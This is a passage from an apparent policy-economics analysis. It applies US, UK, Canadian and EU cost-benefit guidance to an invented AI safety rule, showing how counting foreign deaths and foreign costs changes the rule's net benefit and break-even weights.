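Foreign deaths are easier to leave out at this stage than American ones. An agency that omits American deaths has to explain why, because they belong in its main total and courts expect it to consider important effects. Under the more common reading of the 2003 text, reporting effects abroad is optional, so an official who doubts an estimate of foreign deaths can omit it without explaining why.

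## One AI safety rule assessed under each set of guidance

Suppose a safety rule for AI developers costs $500 million a year and lowers the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe by one in 10,000. The catastrophe would kill one person in every 1,000 in every country, or 8 million people in all. Analysts value each death at $10 million before they apply any weight to foreign deaths. These numbers are invented. The example skips discounting and the tests of evidence, so the results differ only according to whose losses count.

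The rule's yearly benefit is:

*p* × [*V* × (*H* + *w* × *F*) + *L*]

Here *p* is the cut in the catastrophe's yearly probability, *V* is the value per death, *H* is domestic deaths, *F* is foreign deaths, *w* is the foreign weight, and *L* is the indirect domestic losses if the catastrophe happens. Since *p* is one in 10,000 and *V* is $10 million, each death counted in full adds $1,000 a year to the benefit. The rule breaks even at 500,000 such deaths.

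### One death in every 1,000 people

With indirect losses at zero, and ignoring citizens who live abroad, the results are as follows.

| Whose deaths count | Deaths counted | Yearly benefit | Net benefit | Foreign weight needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (340 million people) | 340,000 | $340 million | −$160 million | 2.1% |
| United Kingdom (69 million) | 69,000 | $69 million | −$431 million | 5.4% |
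| Canada (41 million) | 41,000 | $41 million | −$459 million | 5.8% |
| European Union (450 million) | 450,000 | $450 million | −$50 million | 0.7% |
| Everyone (8 billion) | 8,000,000 | $8 billion | $7.5 billion | Not applicable |

In the American analysis, benefits fall $160 million short of costs, and counting the foreign deaths at full weight would add $7.66 billion. Dividing the shortfall by that amount gives the 2.1 percent.

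If only deaths within each country or the EU count, the rule fails in all four places, but by very different margins. It lowers everyone's yearly risk of death by one in 10 million, which is worth $1 a year to each person at this value per death. It costs $1.11 a year for each resident of the EU, $1.47 for each American, $7.25 for each Briton and $12.20 for each Canadian. Canadians are in as much danger as Americans, but the rule fails by more in Canada because fewer people share its fixed cost.

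In reality a Canadian rule would probably cost less, because Canada has fewer developers, and it would also prevent less. If it cost a tenth as much and cut the probability by a tenth as much, the weight needed would still be 5.8 percent.

The weights people might use fall on both sides of these thresholds. Average income outside the United States is roughly an eighth of American income, so a US agency that scaled the value of foreign deaths by income would use a weight of about 12 percent. The benefit would then be nearly $1.3 billion, and the rule would pass easily. At the weight of 1/2,000 that Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki inferred from American aid spending, counting foreign deaths would add less than $4 million to the benefit, and the rule would still fail.

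Blomquist wanted analysts to apply distributional weights, which count a dollar more when it goes to a poorer person, in a supplement rather than in the primary estimate. An agency could do the same with weights on foreign effects by printing the break-even weight below the domestic result.

Indirect domestic losses could also justify the rule without any foreign standing. *L* would have to be $1.6 trillion in the United States, about 5 percent of annual output, and $500 billion in the EU, a smaller share of its output. Losses of that size are conceivable if 8 million people die and trade stops for months. *L* would have to be $4.3 trillion in Britain, roughly its annual output, and $4.6 trillion in Canada, about twice its annual output, and no credible analyst would claim losses that large.

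### All the victims abroad, or no survivors

Now suppose all 8 million people who die are foreigners living outside the regulating country. *H* is zero for every government, and the foreign deaths are worth $8 billion a year at full weight. The rule breaks even at a weight of 6.25 percent in all four places, because the size of the home population no longer matters.

Blomquist pointed out that a regulation's value to Americans depends on where the damage would happen. In this case, all of that value would have to come from indirect losses, altruism or reciprocity. Indirect losses alone would have to reach $5 trillion for the rule to pass.

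If the catastrophe kills everyone instead, each home total is 1,000 times larger than in the original case. The yearly benefit is $340 billion for the United States, $69 billion for the United Kingdom, $41 billion for Canada and $450 billion for the EU. The rule passes in all four without counting anyone abroad. In Canada, where the benefit is smallest, it would still pass if analysts had overestimated the cut in probability by a factor of 80.

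A benefit of $1,000 a year for each American is within the range of the evidence on the value of a statistical life, even though the harm in question is human extinction. The rule reduces each person's risk by one in 10,000 a year, which is about the size of the workplace hazards in the wage studies from which economists estimate the value. The 2003 Circular, which the White House (2003) reprinted in its report on the costs and benefits of regulation, rules out applying the value only to "very large reductions in individual risks". However, the workers in the wage studies were not considering a risk that would also kill everyone else.

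The objection is stronger against a worldwide total. Valuing every life at $10 million gives a benefit of $8 trillion a year, or $1,000 per person. Hundreds of millions of people earn less than that and could not pay it, so the worldwide figure doesn't measure willingness to pay, but the domestic totals don't depend on it.

Between these extremes, the result depends on what share of the home population dies. Home deaths alone justify the rule once the catastrophe kills about 1.1 people per 1,000 in the EU, 1.5 in the United States, 7.2 in the United Kingdom or 12.2 in Canada. Counting harms abroad therefore changes the result mainly for catastrophes that are smaller than this or happen mostly in other countries.

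These estimates assume that the rule cuts the probability of either disaster by the same amount, which favors the extinction case. Many experts would expect extinction to be far less likely than a disaster that kills one person in 1,000, and a rule can't remove more risk than there is. If the rule cut the yearly probability of extinction by only one in 10 million, each home benefit would return to its original value, $340 million for the United States and $41 million for Canada.

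### Where the foreign deaths would go

The table applies the guidance to all three cases. "Disputed" marks a cell where a reasonable official could reach a different answer.

| Guidance | One in 1,000 dies everywhere | All victims abroad | Everyone dies | Provision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 (in force) | Separate line, if the agency chooses (disputed) | Separate line, if the agency chooses (disputed) | Separate line, if the agency chooses (disputed) | The two sentences on scope | An estimate of deaths abroad that OIRA will accept |
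| US, 2023 (rescinded) | Main total (disputed) | Main total (disputed) | Main total (disputed) | The conditions for counting people abroad | A likely foreign response, or harm to a named US interest |
| UK, 2026 | Words only (disputed) | Words only (disputed) | Words only (disputed) | The definition of UK society; national security | Damage to British security |
| Canada, 2022 | Main total, at the value Canadians place on the deaths (disputed) | Main total, at that value (disputed) | Main total, at that value (disputed) | Section 4.1 of the guide | What Canadians would pay |
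| EU, 2021 | Words or numbers beside the costs (disputed) | Words or numbers beside the costs (disputed) | Words or numbers beside the costs (disputed) | The duty to assess significant impacts on third countries | That the impact is significant |

It is disputed whether the 2003 US text requires an agency to report the deaths abroad, but the better reading is that the agency may choose. In the original case, an agency that included them would report a net cost of $160 million in the main total and a foreign benefit of $7.66 billion on the separate line. If all the victims were abroad, the net cost would be $500 million and the foreign benefit $8 billion.

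An agency might also try to move the deaths into the main total by citing a passage about transfers, which are payments that move money without using up resources. In the White House reprint, OMB tells agencies how to treat payments to and from other countries "as long as the analysis is conducted from the United States perspective". That wording implies that an analysis could take another perspective, but it's a weak basis for adding 7.66 million deaths to the total, since under the sentence written for effects abroad, agencies should report those effects separately.

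If the agency can't defend a dollar value for those deaths, it can still report that the rule prevents an expected 766 deaths abroad each year. A reader can then divide the $160 million shortfall by 766 and see that the rule's benefits equal its costs if preventing a death abroad is worth about $209,000.

The 2023 US edition is the most contested, because the agency had to show that one of the conditions applied. In the original case, foreign deaths are not a useful proxy for American deaths, because an analyst who knows that one person in 1,000 dies can calculate the American toll directly. For greenhouse gases, by contrast, OMB explained in the 2023 edition that the available models produced only an "unreasonably incomplete underestimate" of the damage to Americans, which was one reason for using a worldwide figure.

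Reciprocity fits this rule better, because OMB expected other governments to be especially likely to respond with policies of their own when a regulation affects a "global public good", something that benefits people everywhere and that no country can keep for itself. Protection from a catastrophe that strikes every country is an example. But an agency would still have needed evidence that other governments were likely to respond.

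OMB also gave a reason outside the four conditions for counting foreign effects. It said that including them in the primary analysis would "often be appropriate" if that helped inform cooperation with foreign regulators to reduce unnecessary differences between countries' rules and meet shared challenges. An agency working with British and European regulators on a common test for AI models could have used this reason more easily than reciprocity, because it would not have had to predict what the other governments would do. A channel for reporting AI incidents would have given the agency a weaker case, because two countries can exchange reports without aligning their rules.

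Such cooperation could have justified counting the residents of some foreign countries rather than the whole world. If the US agency counted residents of the United Kingdom, Canada and the EU in full and no other foreigners, the benefit would be $900 million a year, and the rule would pass by $400 million.

When all the victims are abroad, the agency would have relied more on national interests and would generally have had to add a supplement showing a $500 million net cost to Americans. When everyone dies, the conditions are just as debatable, but the agency would not need to use them because the domestic total is so large.

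Britain's cells in the table are disputed only because officials "may sometimes" include people who live abroad. The UK government defines a proposal's social value as its value to UK residents, so an official who added nearly 8 million foreign deaths would be changing what the total measures. The official could still mention those deaths when describing damage to national security, and that description would be easy to write for a catastrophe that strikes every ally at once. In the extinction case, it would not increase the $69 billion benefit.

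The Canadian dispute is about evidence of what households would pay to protect people abroad. To make up the $459 million shortfall in the original case, the average Canadian household would have to be willing to pay about $29 a year. If all the victims were abroad, the figure would be about $31. If a survey found an average of $5, preventing the foreign deaths would add $80 million in benefits, and the rule would still fail in both cases. Without a usable survey, the main total would include no value for preventing those deaths.

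A department might argue that it shouldn't have to wait for a survey. It could cite the Government of Canada's directive on regulation, under which a lack of full scientific certainty must not delay "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible harm. This helps a department that is unsure how likely the catastrophe is, but it doesn't help much with the value of foreign lives, because whether a measure is cost-effective depends on whose deaths count.

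The department could also ask to count harms abroad, as Canadian analyses do for greenhouse gases. The argument from non-exclusion fits the original case almost perfectly, since no country could keep the catastrophe out or keep the protection to itself. If the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat agreed and the foreign deaths counted at full value, the Canadian result would change from a net cost of $459 million to a net benefit of $7.5 billion.

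In the EU, the dispute is over what "society as a whole" means. The original case shows a net benefit of $7.5 billion if it means everyone and a net cost of $50 million if it means the Union. The second reading is better, and under it the analysis would probably report the expected 755 deaths a year outside the Union beside the costs. Anyone who valued preventing one of those deaths at more than about $66,000 would support the rule.

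That threshold is low enough that just listing the deaths might change the decision. If all the victims were abroad, the threshold would be $625,000 per death, and a description in words would be the only argument for the rule. If everyone died, the benefit to Europeans would be enough to justify the rule.

### Counting the rule's costs abroad

So far every result has subtracted the whole $500 million, including any part that falls on foreigners. Suppose $300 million of it ends up with people in the regulating country, and $200 million with foreign owners, workers and users. An analyst who gives foreign deaths a weight of *w* should give the foreign costs the same weight:

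net benefit = yearly benefit − (home costs + *w* × foreign costs)

In the original case, this changes the sign of the result in two of the four places.

| Whose deaths count | Net benefit, subtracting all costs | Net benefit, subtracting home costs only | Foreign weight needed with consistent treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −$160 million | $40 million | None |
| United Kingdom | −$431 million | −$231 million | 3.0% |
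| Canada | −$459 million | −$259 million | 3.3% |
| European Union | −$50 million | $150 million | None |

So the rule can pass an American analysis that gives no weight to foreign lives, provided the analysis also gives no weight to foreign costs. To pass on domestic effects alone, the rule would have to cost residents less than $69 million in Britain and less than $41 million in Canada. If all the victims were abroad, giving foreign costs the same weight as foreign lives would lower the weight needed for the rule to pass from 6.25 to about 3.8 percent in every country.

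Leaving out foreign costs matters much less when the analysis counts deaths worldwide. The correct worldwide result is $7.5 billion, and an analyst who omitted foreign costs would report $7.7 billion.

Under an explicit instruction OMB issued in 2023, an agency that counted benefits to noncitizens abroad generally had to count their compliance costs too, and vice versa. The 2003 text has no such instruction, but its treatment of transfers suggests the same principle. In an analysis from the US perspective, payments from the United States to other countries count as costs, and payments from other countries to the United States count as benefits.

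For example, if the safety rule let American developers earn an extra $30 million a year by charging foreign customers more for the same service, the American result would rise from $40 million to $70 million. The worldwide result would not change, because the customers would lose what the developers gained. The 2003 approach makes sense only if the analyst leaves foreigners' gains and losses out of both the costs and the benefits.

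The hard part is working out who finally bears a cost. If foreign developers pay the $200 million at first but recover more than a fifth of it by charging American customers more, the $40 million net benefit becomes a net cost. In 2023 OMB told agencies to include a reasonable estimate of the costs passed on to Americans, unless evidence showed there would be none, and to publish the total imposed abroad so that readers could check the share.

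Canada's test for which businesses are Canadian could raise the net cost there. If $100 million of the foreign cost falls on foreign shareholders of firms that regularly do business in Canada, the department may count it as a Canadian cost. The net cost would then be $359 million instead of $259 million.

Counting foreign costs and benefits consistently doesn't always favour regulation. Suppose the safety rule also delays useful AI systems, such as tools for diagnosing disease, and this costs users abroad another $8 billion a year, a little over a dollar each. American users lose nothing, because American hospitals get the systems first. An analysis limited to Americans would still show the original net benefit of $40 million, but a worldwide one would show a net cost of $500 million. The rule would fail if foreign costs and benefits were given more than about 7 percent of the weight of domestic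 ones. An agency that counted the foreign lives saved but not the foreign cost of the delay would wrongly find a net benefit.
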